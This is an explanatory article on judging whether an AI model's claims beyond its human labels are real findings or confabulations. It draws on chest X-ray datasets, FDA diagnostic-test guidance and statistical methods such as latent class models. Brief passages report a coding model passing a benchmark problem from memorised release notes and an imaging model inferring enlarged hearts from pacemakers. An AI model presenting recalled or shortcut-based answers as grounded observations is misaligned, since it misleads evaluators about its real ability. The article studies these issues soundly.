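# How to tell whether an AI model saw more than its annotators or made it up

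## What does it mean when a model reports something its labels leave out?

Many AI models learn a task from examples that people have annotated, such as X-rays paired with a radiologist's report. Developers then usually grade a model by comparing its output with annotations it wasn't trained on. Annotators work for their own purposes, often in a hurry, and make some mistakes, so a capable model's output will sometimes include details that the annotations omit. Some of these details are real and others are made up, and a language model's output is equally fluent in both cases. Developers can't tell them apart from the annotations alone, and the problem grows as models approach the skill of the people who label their data.

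For example, a radiologist might report fluid around the left lung (pleural effusion) on a chest X-ray and write nothing about the heart. A model that drafts reports from images might also report the fluid, but add that the heart is enlarged (cardiomegaly). A program that scores the model's draft against the radiologist's report would count the fluid as correct and the enlarged heart as a false positive.

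*Reference labels* are the human annotations, reports or database entries that a model trains on or that its developers score it against. Here they come from the radiologist's report. The model's statement that the heart is enlarged is an *extra claim*, meaning one that the reference labels omit. If the heart is enlarged and the image supports the claim, it is a *missed finding*. If the image does not support the claim but the model presents the enlargement as something seen, it is a *confabulation*.

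The scoring program could count the heart as an error only because someone had earlier recorded a missing mention as a "no". For example, in CheXpert, a public dataset of 224,316 chest X-rays from Stanford Hospital, software reads each report and labels each of 14 conditions as positive, negative, uncertain or blank. Blank means that the report never mentioned the condition. But training and scoring usually require a yes or a no, and *VisualCheXbert* (Jain, Smit and colleagues, 2021) explains that researchers typically convert the blanks to negatives. After that step, the label is the same whether the radiologist checked the heart and found it normal or never wrote about it.

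### Why a report might omit an enlarged heart

The radiologist who wrote the report may have overlooked the finding. Jain and colleagues asked a radiologist to explain cases in which labels taken from CheXpert reports disagreed with a panel of five radiologists who had looked only at the images. In one case, the report left out a pleural effusion that the panel had seen, and the reviewer thought this was simply a mistake.

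The radiologist may also have seen the enlarged heart and had no reason to write about it. Patients in intensive care have repeated chest X-rays, and radiologists do not consistently describe an enlarged heart on them unless it has changed in an important way. Leaving it out is not a mistake, because the radiologist wrote the report for the doctors treating the patient, and someone else later used it as a list of everything in the image.

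Differences in definitions and thresholds also cause disagreements. The reviewer traced one disagreement over pleural effusion to a borderline amount of fluid. Labelling instructions can matter even more. The radiologists who labelled the CheXpert reports had to mark only the most specific condition, so if they marked an enlarged heart, they left blank the broader category of "enlarged cardiomediastinum", a widening of the heart and the structures around it. The panel that labelled the images had no such rule. In 223 of 500 studies, the panel marked the broader category present where the report labels had it as absent, a gap that Jain and colleagues attribute to the rule. Scoring against the report labels could have counted a model's correct finding as a false positive in each of those 223 studies.

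Sometimes the radiologist's report includes the finding but the dataset's labels omit it. In another of the reviewed cases, the radiologist had recorded the enlarged heart in the detailed "Findings" section, but the labeller saw only the closing "Impression". Labelling software also makes errors, and it can add a label that the report doesn't support. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, reproduce a report that concludes "No focal consolidation to suggest pneumonia", which the software had labelled as pneumonia.

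The heart may instead be of normal size, which would make the extra claim false. Or the heart may be enlarged, but the model inferred this from something other than the heart. Rafferty and Rajan point out that pacemakers and defibrillators in CheXpert images can stand in for chronic heart disease. A model that has learned this association may report an enlarged heart whenever it detects a pacemaker, and it will often be right.

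### Truth and grounds

Whether a model's claim is true does not settle whether the model had grounds to make it. The apparent size of a heart on an X-ray depends partly on how the patient was positioned, so a careful reader can have good grounds for saying a heart is enlarged when it is not. In the pacemaker case, the model's claim is true, but it is still a confabulation under the definitions above, because the model presents as an observation something it did not observe.

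An ultrasound scan of the heart would show whether it is enlarged, as the model claims, but not what the model based its claim on. The basis matters because a model that relies on pacemakers will keep reporting enlarged hearts in people who have a pacemaker and a normal heart, and will tend to miss enlarged hearts in people without a pacemaker. Confirming one claim, or even ten, would not reveal this problem if all the patients had pacemakers.

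In one programming case, a model's written reasoning revealed the source of its correct answer. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of a popular benchmark that tests whether models can fix bugs in real software. The company's model GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible. One of them could be passed only by adding a parameter called `edit_only`, which the problem statement did not explicitly ask for. In its reasoning, the model recalled that a particular version of the software had introduced this parameter, so it had evidently seen the release notes in training. The model had a reason for its correct answer, but that reason was a memory of the outcome and didn't come from the problem it was given.

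### How much chest X-ray reports omit

These distinctions matter in practice because chest X-ray labels are far from complete. In the 500 studies that Jain and colleagues examined, the panel majority found 151 enlarged hearts, 101 of which were absent according to the report labels. That figure overstates what radiologists left unwritten, since the labels came from the Impression section alone. Another 15 hearts were enlarged according to the report labels but not according to the panel.

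Pleural effusion showed the opposite imbalance, with 11 cases found on the image but missing from the report labels, and 65 in the report labels but not found on the image. Jain and colleagues suspect that thresholds and context explain much of this. The reporting radiologists had earlier films and could write that an effusion had "decreased", while the panel had only one film and saw too little fluid to call. An expert panel's reading is therefore not necessarily more reliable than the report. *Caveats in Generating Medical Imaging Labels from Radiology Reports* (2019) also records errors in both directions. Of 1,000 chest X-ray studies, 239 had reports labelled normal although the image was read as abnormal, and 194 had reports labelled abnormal although image review found nothing.

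The most direct recent measurement comes from Kobayashi, Ramesh and colleagues (2026), who used it to motivate a new training method in *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation*. They drew 332 CheXpert films, balanced by age, sex and whether the original report mentioned an effusion. Radiologists working independently, with access to clinical notes and several views of the chest, rated each finding on a five-point scale from "definitely absent" to "definitely present". The researchers compared these ratings with both the Findings and the Impression of the original report, which removes the main weakness of the earlier count.

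| Finding | Share of films with the finding whose report omitted it | Share of films without a mention that had the finding |
|---|---|---|
| Pleural effusion | 16 of 142 (11.3%) | 16 of 81 (19.8%) |
| Atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung) | 21 of 55 (38.2%) | 21 of 213 (9.9%) |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 14 of 32 (43.8%) | 14 of 195 (7.2%) |

"With the finding" means that at least one radiologist thought the finding was definitely or probably present, even if the other disagreed. Requiring both to agree could only have shortened the list of omitted findings. The study enrolled four radiologists but kept only the two who had contributed more than five annotations. The samples are also small, so with 32 enlarged hearts, the 95% confidence interval for the omission rate runs from roughly 28% to 61%. The table is therefore good evidence that reports omit a lot, but weaker evidence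 of the exact rate.

Both figures for the heart describe the same 14 films. Reports omitted 14 of the 32 enlarged hearts, which is nearly half. Because most hearts are not enlarged, those 14 make up only about 7% of the 195 films whose reports didn't mention an enlarged heart.

The omission rate shows how much incomplete labels can lower a good model's score. If a model agreed perfectly with the radiologists' reading, it would report 32 enlarged hearts, but the scoring program would accept only 18, so the model would appear to be right only 56% of the time. A model that reproduced the original reports exactly would get full marks while missing 14 enlarged hearts. Anyone who knew only the omission rate might conclude that extra claims are usually true. But the other figure gives a strong reason to doubt that, because an unmentioned heart has only a 7.2% chance of being enlarged before considering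 any model's output.

### What share of extra claims would be true?

Suppose a model mentions an enlarged heart on 80% of the 14 films where one is hidden, and wrongly mentions one on 10% of the other 181. These rates are made up, but they would describe a fairly capable model. It would make about 29 extra claims, of which about 11 (0.8 × 14) would be true and 18 (0.1 × 181) false, so about 38% of its extra claims would be true.

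The model has recovered most of what the reports omitted, but 18 of its 29 extra claims are wrong. The scoring program rejects all 29, including the 11 that are correct, so believing every extra claim and rejecting every one are both poor policies.

In general, let *h* be the share of unmentioned films that hide the finding, *s* the share of hidden cases that the model mentions, and *f* the share of the remaining films on which it mentions the finding wrongly. The share of extra claims that are true is then

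*sh* / (*sh* + *f*(1 − *h*)).

The result is sensitive to *h*. If the same model, with the same 80% and 10% rates, looks for pleural effusion, which is present in 16 of the 81 films where it goes unmentioned, about two-thirds of its extra claims are true. The result is also sensitive to *f*. If the model wrongly mentioned the heart in 2% of films instead of 10%, the true share would rise from 38% to about three-quarters. So how far to trust a model's extra claims varies, even for one model reading one set of films.

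The least certain assumption is that the model catches 80% of hidden cases. Developers usually measure this rate on labeled cases, and hidden ones may be harder to catch. There is some evidence that hidden enlarged hearts are at least different. In the separate set of 500 films read by five radiologists, Kobayashi and colleagues found a statistically significant difference between the images of reported and unreported enlarged hearts, but found none for effusion or atelectasis. If the model caught only half of the hidden enlarged hearts, the share of its extra claims that are true would fall to 28%.

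In *In-Domain Supervised Pathology Report Classification*, Hands, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to pick out laboratory reports that describe a cancer a Kentucky registry has to count. Their labels came largely from a single specialist who sorted reports quickly and tried above all not to miss a case. The labels erred mainly by including too much. When reviewers re-read 600 reports in full, they overturned 62 of the 300 "reportable" labels and just 1 of the 300 "non-reportable" ones. The researchers also read 30 reports that the model had called reportable but that were labelled non-reportable. Nine of them clearly did describe a reportable condition, a much higher share than the 1-in-300 error rate would suggest.

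The two results are compatible. A model that works at all is more likely to make extra claims where the labels are wrong, so the labels it disputes should be wrong more often than labels in general. It is harder to say how much the error rate rose in Kentucky, because the two samples were drawn differently. Most of the 300 non-reportable reports came from a pool that an earlier filter had rejected, while the 30 came in equal parts from three pools, one of which held only reports on patients with a registered cancer. Hands and colleagues also call the smaller review "not rigorous".

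### Labels for text and code

Wrong labels also occur outside medicine. Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, looked at four text datasets in which annotators had judged whether one passage was factually consistent with another. They gave 160 examples from each dataset to four language models, using four differently worded prompts with each model, and averaged the results. The averaged judgment disagreed with the original label in 17.5% to 39.4% of examples, depending on the dataset. Two experts then judged the disputed examples without seeing the original labels or the models' judgments. They concluded that between 6.2% and 21.2% of all the labels examined were wrong.

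One of the errors concerns a passage that describes Hillary Clinton as the Democratic nominee for president in 2016. An annotator labeled the sentence "She is the nominee in 2016" inconsistent with the passage, and the experts reversed the label. Here the annotator considered the question and got it wrong, whereas an X-ray report that doesn't mention a finding gives no answer about it, but both affect a model's score in the same way.

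When the models and the labels disagreed, the experts sided with the models about 62% of the time on the dialogue dataset but only about 28% of the time on the paraphrase dataset. Correcting the labels still changed the models' scores and ranking. GPT-4's score rose from 0.81 to 0.93, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A smaller model that the researchers had trained on examples with the original kind of label dropped from second place to eighth out of nine. Part of the general rise in scores came from the method, however. The experts, who were two of the paper's own authors, re-judged only the examples on which the language models and the labels disagreed. Where both were wrong, the label stayed wrong and the models got credit for matching it.

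Programming benchmarks use automatic tests in place of labels. *SWE-bench Verified*, a page by Epoch AI, a research group that evaluates AI models, describes one such benchmark, which OpenAI audited. A model receives a collection of code and a description of a fault, changes the code without seeing the tests, and passes if the tests run successfully on the result. Three annotators had reviewed every problem in advance to remove unfair ones. Epoch AI had earlier estimated the remaining error rate at 5–10%, and its page now carries the tag "Flawed".

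OpenAI found more errors than that when it audited 138 of the 500 problems, which its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit judged 59.4% of the 138 materially flawed. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. For example, one set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that was not in the problem description, so a working fix that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that were not in the description.

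The auditors picked problems that a model often failed, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. But it amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the full set, before counting any flaws in the 362 problems that nobody re-examined. OpenAI has an interest in the verdict because the audit reviewed its own models' failures. However, the function name example is easy to check and does not depend on anyone's opinion of the models.

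OpenAI at first advised developers to switch to a successor, SWE-Bench Pro. It withdrew the advice after a second audit, described in its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, in which it estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Some tests again rejected correct work, and others checked so little that incomplete repairs could pass. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports on the second problem in the older benchmark. METR, which evaluates AI models, had four maintainers of the software projects review AI-written changes that had passed the automatic tests, and they would have rejected many of them.

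## Can comparing a model with its labels show which of them is right?

In each of these cases, people found the faulty labels or tests by going back to the films, passages or code. The models' scores could not have revealed them, because a score against labels only counts how often the model and the labels disagree. It doesn't show which is wrong when they disagree, and it misses any errors they share.

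### One table, opposite explanations

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) faces the same problem when a manufacturer compares a new medical test with an older, imperfect one. Its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) uses a made-up example with 220 people. The same arithmetic applies to a model and its reference labels, so the table below replaces the new test with the model and the older test with the labels.

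| | Labels positive | Labels negative |
|---|---|---|
| Model positive | 40 | 5 |
| Model negative | 4 | 171 |

The model and the labels disagree about nine people. If the labels are always right, the model missed 4 of the 44 people who have the condition and wrongly flagged 5 of the 176 who don't. If the model is always right, the labels missed 5 of the 45 people who have it and wrongly flagged 4 of the 175 who don't. Both explanations produce the same table, so the table can't show whether the model is better or worse than its labels. The FDA concludes, "There is no statistical solution to determining which scenario is the true situation."

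This is because the table has fewer free numbers than there are unknowns. The four cells must add up to 220, so only three of them are free to vary. Those three numbers depend on at least five unknowns: how common the condition is, and the sensitivity and specificity of both the model and the labels. (*Sensitivity* is the share of true cases that a test flags, and *specificity* is the share of people without the condition that it does not flag.) Many combinations of the five fit the same table, so statisticians say that the data do not *identify* them. A larger study of 220,000 people would make the three numbers more precise, but the same combinations would still fit.

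For this reason the FDA asks manufacturers not to use the words "sensitivity" and "specificity" for a comparison with an imperfect standard. It recommends "positive percent agreement", here 40 of 44 (90.9%), and "negative percent agreement", here 171 of 176 (97.2%). Even these figures depend on how common the condition is. If the example had four times as many people without the condition, and both tests behaved exactly as before in people with and without it, positive agreement would drop from 90.9% to 76.8%, because false positives would make up 16 of the older test's 56 positives instead of 4 of 44. An AI model could look worse at one hospital than at another for the same reason.

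When a model is much less accurate than its labels, comparing the two can still show that most of the disagreements are the model's errors. *TamilEOT* (2026) describes a dataset for detecting when a Tamil speaker on the telephone has finished talking. The paper estimates that its labels are about 97.1% accurate, and the best model agrees with them 86.1% of the time. Wrong labels can explain about 3 of the 14 points of disagreement, so the model must be responsible for at least 11. As a model's agreement gets closer to 97%, it becomes harder to tell from the score whether the remaining errors are in the model's answers or the labels.

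### Rechecking only the disagreements

One possible remedy is to find out the truth about each of the nine disputed people and correct the labels. Laboratories call this *discrepant analysis* or *discrepant resolution*, and in the 1990s it caused a long dispute over tests for chlamydia, a sexually transmitted infection.

The standard test was cell culture, in which a laboratory tries to grow the bacterium from a specimen. Researchers generally agreed that culture almost never gives a positive result for an uninfected person but misses some infections. New tests that amplified the bacterium's DNA then gave positive results for people whose cultures were negative. These results all counted as false positives when scored against culture, although many were infections that culture had missed. So researchers ran a further test on the disputed specimens, replaced the culture result where the further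 test contradicted it, and recalculated the new test's sensitivity and specificity. Alonzo and Pepe (1998), in *Assessing the Accuracy of a New Diagnostic Test*, trace the practice to at least 1984 and list its use for gonorrhoea, tuberculosis, hepatitis C and several other infections.

The best argument for discrepant analysis was that trusting culture alone could be worse. *Evaluation of bias in diagnostic-test sensitivity and specificity estimates* (Green, Black and Johnson, 1998) compared the errors from the two methods and found that, for specificity, the bias from discrepant analysis was small and generally less than that from using culture.

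An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose that 50 people are infected and 1,000 are not. The DNA test finds 90% of infections, culture finds 80%, their misses are unrelated, and neither ever flags an uninfected person. The DNA test will find nine infections that culture missed. Scoring it against culture counts those nine as false positives, so its specificity appears to be 99.1% when it is really 100%. A sound recheck of the nine removes this error and gives a sensitivity of 45 out of 49, or 92%. That is slightly above the true 90% because nobody rechecked the one infection that both tests missed.

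Errors in culture affect the sensitivity estimate much more. If culture wrongly flags just 1% of uninfected people, it adds ten false infections to the count. In the version of the method that Green and colleagues analysed, laboratories retested only specimens that were positive on the DNA test and negative on culture, so these ten would stay in the count as infections that the DNA test had missed. The test's apparent sensitivity would fall to 45 out of 59, or 76%. Green and colleagues warned that the sensitivity estimate depends critically on whether culture's specificity is exactly 100% or slightly less.

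Hadgu (1996) had begun the criticism of the method in *The Lancet* with *The Discrepancy in Discrepant Analysis*. The main objection, as Alonzo and Pepe set it out, is that the standard depends on the test under evaluation, because a specimen is rechecked only if the new test disagrees with culture. Hadgu and others also showed algebraically that the method overstates sensitivity and specificity even when the recheck is perfect. *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis* likewise found that the bias usually favours the new test. An imperfect recheck can make the bias worse, especially if it tends to make the same mistakes as the new test.

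### The 220 people in full

The FDA sided with the critics and called discrepant analysis "just a more complicated wrong solution". Its example gives the true condition of all 220 people, as a *reference standard* (the best available method for establishing the truth) would reveal it:

| Model | Labels | People | Have the condition | Don't have it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 40 | 39 | 1 |
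| Positive | Negative | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Negative | Positive | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Negative | Negative | 171 | 6 | 165 |
| **Total** | | **220** | **51** | **169** |

Someone who rechecks only the nine disagreements will find that the model was right about eight people and the labels about one. Correcting the labels adds five people to the group that is positive according to both the model and the labels, for a total of 45, and three to the group that is negative according to both, for a total of 174. The one remaining disagreement is a case that the model missed. The model now appears to have a sensitivity of 45/46 (97.8%) and a specificity of 174/174 (100%).

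The model's true sensitivity is 44/51 (86.3%) and its true specificity is 168/169 (99.4%). The recheck didn't include the seven people for whom the model and the labels agreed but were wrong, six with the condition and one without. The estimated sensitivity was already too high before the recheck, at 90.9%, and the recheck moved it further from the true value.

Revising the labels in this way can turn a disagreement into an agreement but never the reverse, so the model's score can only rise. As the FDA points out, even replacing the recheck with coin flips would improve the score. On average, coin flips would settle half of the nine disputes in the model's favor and raise overall agreement from 95.9% to about 98%. Nahum and colleagues' recheck of text labels had the same one-way design.

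*Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2019), a review of 209 articles, notes that experts typically advise against the method because of this bias. Laboratories still use it. *Clinical Performance of the Xpert® CT/NG Test* (2022), a study in Chinese hospitals, reports a sensitivity of 100% for chlamydia in urine "after discrepant resolution".

### Rechecking some of the agreements too

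For an estimate of the model's accuracy that avoids this bias, the FDA requires the recheck to use a reference standard and to include at least some of the people on whom the model and the labels agree. Rechecking all 220 people would be simplest, but most of the agreed results are negative, and a random sample of those is enough.

In the example, a researcher could recheck the nine disagreements, all 40 agreed positives and a random 57 of the 171 agreed negatives. The 57 are a third of their group, so on average they will include two of the six hidden cases. Each person in the sample stands for three people in the group, so two cases imply six. The estimated sensitivity is then

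(39 + 5) / (39 + 5 + 1 + 6) = 44/51,

which is the true value. The other 55 people in the sample stand for 165 without the condition, which gives the true specificity of 168/169. The researcher has rechecked 106 people and not 220. The same sample also shows how much the labels omit, since 11 of the 176 people labelled negative have the condition.

The sample of 57 would contain two hidden cases only on average. There is about an 8% chance that it contains none, and the estimated sensitivity would then be 44/45 (97.8%), as misleading as the figure from discrepant analysis. If it contained four, the estimate would be 77%. When hidden cases are rare, the estimated sensitivity depends heavily on a few people, so it needs a confidence interval and should preferably come from a large sample.

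The accuracy estimate for the *TamilEOT* labels came from a sample of this kind, in which one listener checked 197 clips. The labels were right on 99.3% of clips where two sources of evidence agreed and on 93.5% where they conflicted. Weighting these figures by the size of each group gives 97.1%. Assuming that all the agreed labels were right would have given 97.5%. The difference is small, but nobody could have known that without checking some of the agreed labels. All seven labellers disagreed with the listener on three clips, and a second listen showed that the labellers were right. This comparison would not have exposed mistakes that the listener and the labellers shared.

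Researchers who already know how often the labels are wrong can make a correction without rechecking every item. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives the formula for people who grade a model's answers as right or wrong. Let *θ* be the share of answers that are really right, *s* the chance that a grader accepts a right answer, and *a* the chance that a grader accepts a wrong one. The share of answers that graders accept is

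*r* = *sθ* + *a*(1 − *θ*), and so *θ* = (*r* − *a*) / (*s* − *a*).

If a model is right 95% of the time, and graders accept 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, the model will score 86.5%. The second formula recovers the 95%, but it requires *s* and *a*, and finding those requires some items whose correct answers are known.

The correction also fails when the graders can hardly tell right from wrong, because *s* − *a* is then close to zero. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) had this problem when it estimated how many labels in image benchmarks were wrong. On one benchmark, AI judges flagged 1 of the 14 labels that a human annotator considered wrong, so *s* − *a* was only 0.06. The corrected estimate was that 43% of the labels were wrong, with an interval from 16% to 70%.

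### What rechecking the extra claims can show

The objections to discrepant analysis concern the model's overall accuracy. Someone who only wants to know whether a model's extra claims are real findings can learn a lot by rechecking just those claims. In the FDA example, the model flagged five people whom the labels didn't, and all five have the condition, regardless of what is true of the other 215.

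A study by Wu and colleagues, which Alonzo and Pepe reanalyse, shows the same thing in real data. The researchers tested 324 specimens from clinics in China and Taiwan using culture, a test for bacterial proteins (an antigen test), and a DNA test called PCR. The antigen test flagged 27 specimens, seven of which were negative on culture. PCR confirmed four of those seven, which raised the share of positives counted as true from 20 of 27 (74.1%) by culture alone to 24 of 27 (88.9%). Alonzo and Pepe prove that running PCR on every culture-negative specimen would give the same share, because the additional specimens were all negative on the antigen test. They conclude that a researcher who wants only this share can use discrepant analysis, with care.

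Rechecking all the disagreements can also show whether the model or the labels are right more often. Where they agree, both are right or both are wrong, so those results don't affect the comparison. The model was right in eight disagreements and the labels in one, so the model was right about seven more people. The recheck doesn't show how many people each was right about in total. If every agreed result were correct, the totals would be 219 for the model and 212 for the labels, but they were actually 212 and 205.

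All of this assumes that the recheck is sound. *A retrospective evaluation of the Euroarray STI-11 multiplex system*, which concerns a test for sexually transmitted infections, reports that a further PCR confirmed 17 of 19 unexpected positives. But the further PCR used the same DNA preparation as the test it was checking, so if stray DNA had contaminated a preparation, both tests could have detected it. A similar problem arises when a second AI model confirms the first model's extra claims from the same image, or when a radiologist can see those claims while checking the image.

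### Combining several imperfect standards

Often no reference standard exists, or nobody can afford to apply it. Alonzo and Pepe proposed a *composite reference standard*, which combines several imperfect tests by a rule fixed in advance and excludes the test under evaluation. For chlamydia, their rule counts a person as infected if either culture or PCR is positive. The rule gives the following results for the antigen test in the 324 specimens:

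| Standard | Infections | Sensitivity | Specificity | Share of positives that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Culture alone | 23 | 20/23 (87.0%) | 294/301 (97.7%) | 20/27 (74.1%) |
| Discrepant analysis | 26 | 24/26 (92.3%) | 295/298 (99.0%) | 24/27 (88.9%) |
| Composite | 29 | 24/29 (82.8%) | 292/295 (99.0%) | 24/27 (88.9%) |

The composite standard gives a lower sensitivity than discrepant analysis for two reasons. PCR found two infections among the 294 specimens that were negative on both culture and the antigen test. The composite rule also counts as infected one specimen that was positive on culture but negative on the other two tests. If PCR had found nine infections among the 294, still only 3%, the antigen test's sensitivity would have been 67% and its specificity would barely have changed. As before, PCR can be run on a random sample of the 294 instead of all of them. In these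 data, testing half would increase the standard error of the sensitivity by 15%.

A rule that accepts a positive from any test also accepts every test's false positives. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives a constructed example in which 20% of people are infected and a new test detects 80% of infections. One reference test detects only half of the infections but never flags an uninfected person. If its misses are unrelated to the new test's, the new test's measured sensitivity is 80%, which is correct. The example then adds a second reference test, whose figures imply that it flags about 15% of uninfected people. If a positive on either reference test counts as an infection, 305 of 1,000 people would be labelled infected, 120 of them wrongly. The new test would flag 160 of the 305, so its measured sensitivity would fall to 52.5%.

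In *Bias due to composite reference standards in diagnostic accuracy studies*, Schiller, van Smeden and colleagues (2015) conclude that a composite of this kind is sure to improve on a single imperfect test only if every component has perfect specificity and the composite's errors are unrelated to those of the new test. Chest X-ray labels are unlikely to have perfect specificity, since Jain and colleagues' panel did not see many of the labelled pleural effusions.

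### Estimating the truth from patterns of agreement

*Latent class models* dispense with a standard altogether. They treat the truth about each case as an unobserved (latent) variable and estimate it, together with everyone's error rates, from how often different tests or annotators agree. To do this they usually assume *conditional independence*. Write *D* = 1 if a patient has the condition, *M* = 1 if the model reports it and *L* = 1 if the label does. The assumption is that

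P(*M* = 1, *L* = 1 | *D* = 1) = P(*M* = 1 | *D* = 1) × P(*L* = 1 | *D* = 1),

and likewise for every other combination of results and for patients without the condition. In words, once you know whether a heart is enlarged, learning what the label says tells you nothing more about what the model will say.

With this assumption, each cell of the table becomes a simple function of the unknowns. If *p* is the share of patients with the condition, and *s* and *c* are sensitivity and specificity, the chance that the model and the label are both positive is

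*p* *s*<sub>M</sub> *s*<sub>L</sub> + (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*<sub>M</sub>)(1 − *c*<sub>L</sub>).

One table still provides only three numbers for five unknowns. Hui and Walter showed in 1980 that adding a second population can solve this, because two tables provide six numbers and the only new unknown is the second population's prevalence. As *Evaluation of three 3ABC ELISAs for foot-and-mouth disease non-structural antibodies* explains, this works only if the prevalence differs between the populations, the tests behave the same way in both, and conditional independence holds. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) adapts the idea to AI by grouping cases by the model's own score and using two unreliable labels as the two tests. Annotators would then have to be equally reliable in both groups, which is doubtful if the cases with high scores are also the obvious ones.

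A third test or annotator removes the need for a second population, because three yes-or-no results can form eight patterns, whose frequencies give seven independent numbers for seven unknowns. Dawid and Skene's 1979 method, which *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) calls the canonical annotator model, extends this to any number of annotators. It starts with a rough guess at the truth, such as the majority vote, and estimates each annotator's error rates against that guess. It then revises the guess by giving more weight to annotators who seem reliable, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

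The data alone can't even show that the annotators are better than chance. If every estimated "yes" and "no" were swapped, and every annotator were as bad as they had seemed good, the fit would be identical. Kadane (2026), in *A Dirichlet‐Multinomial Gibbs Algorithm for Assessing the Accuracy of Binary Tests*, calls this the mirror solution and rejects it for chlamydia tests because of prior belief. Few people would object to ruling it out this way, but the assumption of conditional independence is much harder to defend.

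Alonzo and Pepe give an extreme case in which assuming independence fails. Half of a group of people have an infection, and each of three tests finds 80% of infections and never flags an uninfected person, but all three miss the same people. As a result, 40% of the group test positive on all three tests and 60% test negative on all three. Three perfect tests in a group with 40% infected would produce the same data, so a model that assumes independence will find that the tests are perfect and count the infected people they missed as uninfected.

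Real data rarely fail so completely, but the assumption can still determine the result. Kadane reanalysed four chlamydia tests on 3,551 patients: culture, a DNA probe, and two DNA-amplification tests, PCR and LCR. All four tests were negative in 85.7% of patients and positive in 5.9%, so the accuracy estimates depend mainly on the remaining 8% or so. Fifty-nine of those patients were positive only on PCR and LCR.

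If PCR and LCR err independently, the 59 are strong evidence that culture missed infections. At the false-positive rates that Kadane estimates, about 3% for each test, both would be falsely positive in only about three uninfected patients, so most of the 59 would have to be infected. But both tests detect the bacterium's DNA, so whatever causes an error in one may well cause the same error in the other. Kadane therefore let their errors depend on each other, following Dendukuri, Hadgu and Wang, in *Modeling Conditional Dependence Between Diagnostic Tests Due To Multiple Latent Variables*. With that change, culture had the highest estimated sensitivity, at 95%, against 87% for LCR and 81% for PCR.

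This is the opposite of what most people in the 1990s dispute believed, but it doesn't settle the matter. Kadane says that grouping the tests differently could give rather different results. Part of the difficulty is defining "infected", since a DNA test can detect traces of the bacterium in someone even when it won't grow from their sample.

More elaborate models can't fully solve the problem. *Bayesian approaches to modeling the conditional dependence between multiple diagnostic tests* (2001) explains that, without outside information, a model that allows for dependence needs results from at least four tests. The FDA warns that different models can fit the data equally well yet give very different sensitivities, and recommends reporting results under a range of assumptions. Still, *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, a simulation study,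 found that wrongly assuming independence does much less harm than treating an imperfect test as perfect. A latent class model could therefore be an improvement for AI developers who now score models against a single set of labels, even though its estimates will be somewhat wrong.

### Why a model trained on the labels shares their errors

Independence is least plausible when one of the tests learned from the other. A model trained on radiologists' reports gets a better training score by leaving out whatever the radiologists left out. If they tend not to mention mildly enlarged hearts in intensive care, the model will learn not to mention them either. Kobayashi and colleagues found a difference between images of reported and unreported enlarged hearts, which suggests that there is a pattern to learn. The drop in rank of Nahum and colleagues' label-trained model suggests the same.

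Even a model that never saw the labels in training will share some of their errors, because some cases, such as a faint shadow on an X-ray, are hard for both annotators and models. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* gives this as a common reason why medical tests don't err independently among patients with the same true disease status, since the sensitivity of every test may depend on how severe the condition is.

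The FDA example contains errors of this kind. The labels missed 11 of the 51 people with the condition, and the model missed 7. If the misses were unrelated, we would expect one or two people to be missed by both, but six were. The model missed 6 of the 11 cases that the labels missed (55%) and only 1 of the 40 that the labels caught (2.5%). Measuring the model on labelled cases therefore tests it almost entirely on the 40 easier ones.

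A moderate correlation between the tests' errors is enough to distort the result. In the typhoid example, the new test finds 80 of every 100 infections and the reference test finds 50. If their errors were unrelated, the new test would find 40 of those 50. If their results in infected people have a correlation of 0.4, the new test finds 48 of the 50 infections the reference test found and only 32 of the 50 it missed. The new test's true sensitivity is still 80%, but it appears to be 96% when measured against the reference test.

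A second model that learned from the same reports would supply the third "test" that a latent class model needs, but its errors would not be independent of the first model's. The latent class model would count the two models' agreement as separate evidence and overestimate the accuracy of both. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) describes the same problem for language models that share training data. The second model would also be a poor check on extra claims, since it may have learned the same shortcut, such as relying on pacemakers. An ultrasound scan of the heart can also be wrong, but its errors don't come from what radiologists chose to write in their reports.

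## How should experts re-examine the disputed claims?

Developers can't go back and do ultrasound scans on most of the patients in an old X-ray dataset, but they can ask radiologists to look at the films again. A second reading introduces its own errors, because reviewers may use a different definition from the original annotators, defer to a senior colleague, or accept a claim because someone has already made it. A careful protocol can reduce these errors.

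### A protocol for the review

Suppose a model has reported enlarged hearts on 200 films whose reports don't mention one, and a hospital wants to know how many of the claims are true. The hospital could check them as follows.

1. Write down what counts as an enlarged heart before anyone looks at the films, for example a heart more than half as wide as the chest. Otherwise two radiologists who see the same thing may disagree only because their thresholds differ.
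2. Mix the 200 films with others that nobody disputes, some with an enlarged heart and some without. Reviewers who know that every film is disputed will expect to find something. The undisputed films also serve as *control items*, which measure the reviewers' own errors.
3. Hide which films are disputed and what the model claimed. Asking "Is this heart enlarged?" about every film avoids *anchoring*, the pull of an answer that the reviewer has already seen, as well as any prejudice for or against AI.
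4. Have at least three radiologists judge each film separately before any discussion, so that a confident colleague can't sway the others' first judgments.
5. Let them answer "cannot tell". If they must say yes or no, some of their answers will be guesses that look like findings.
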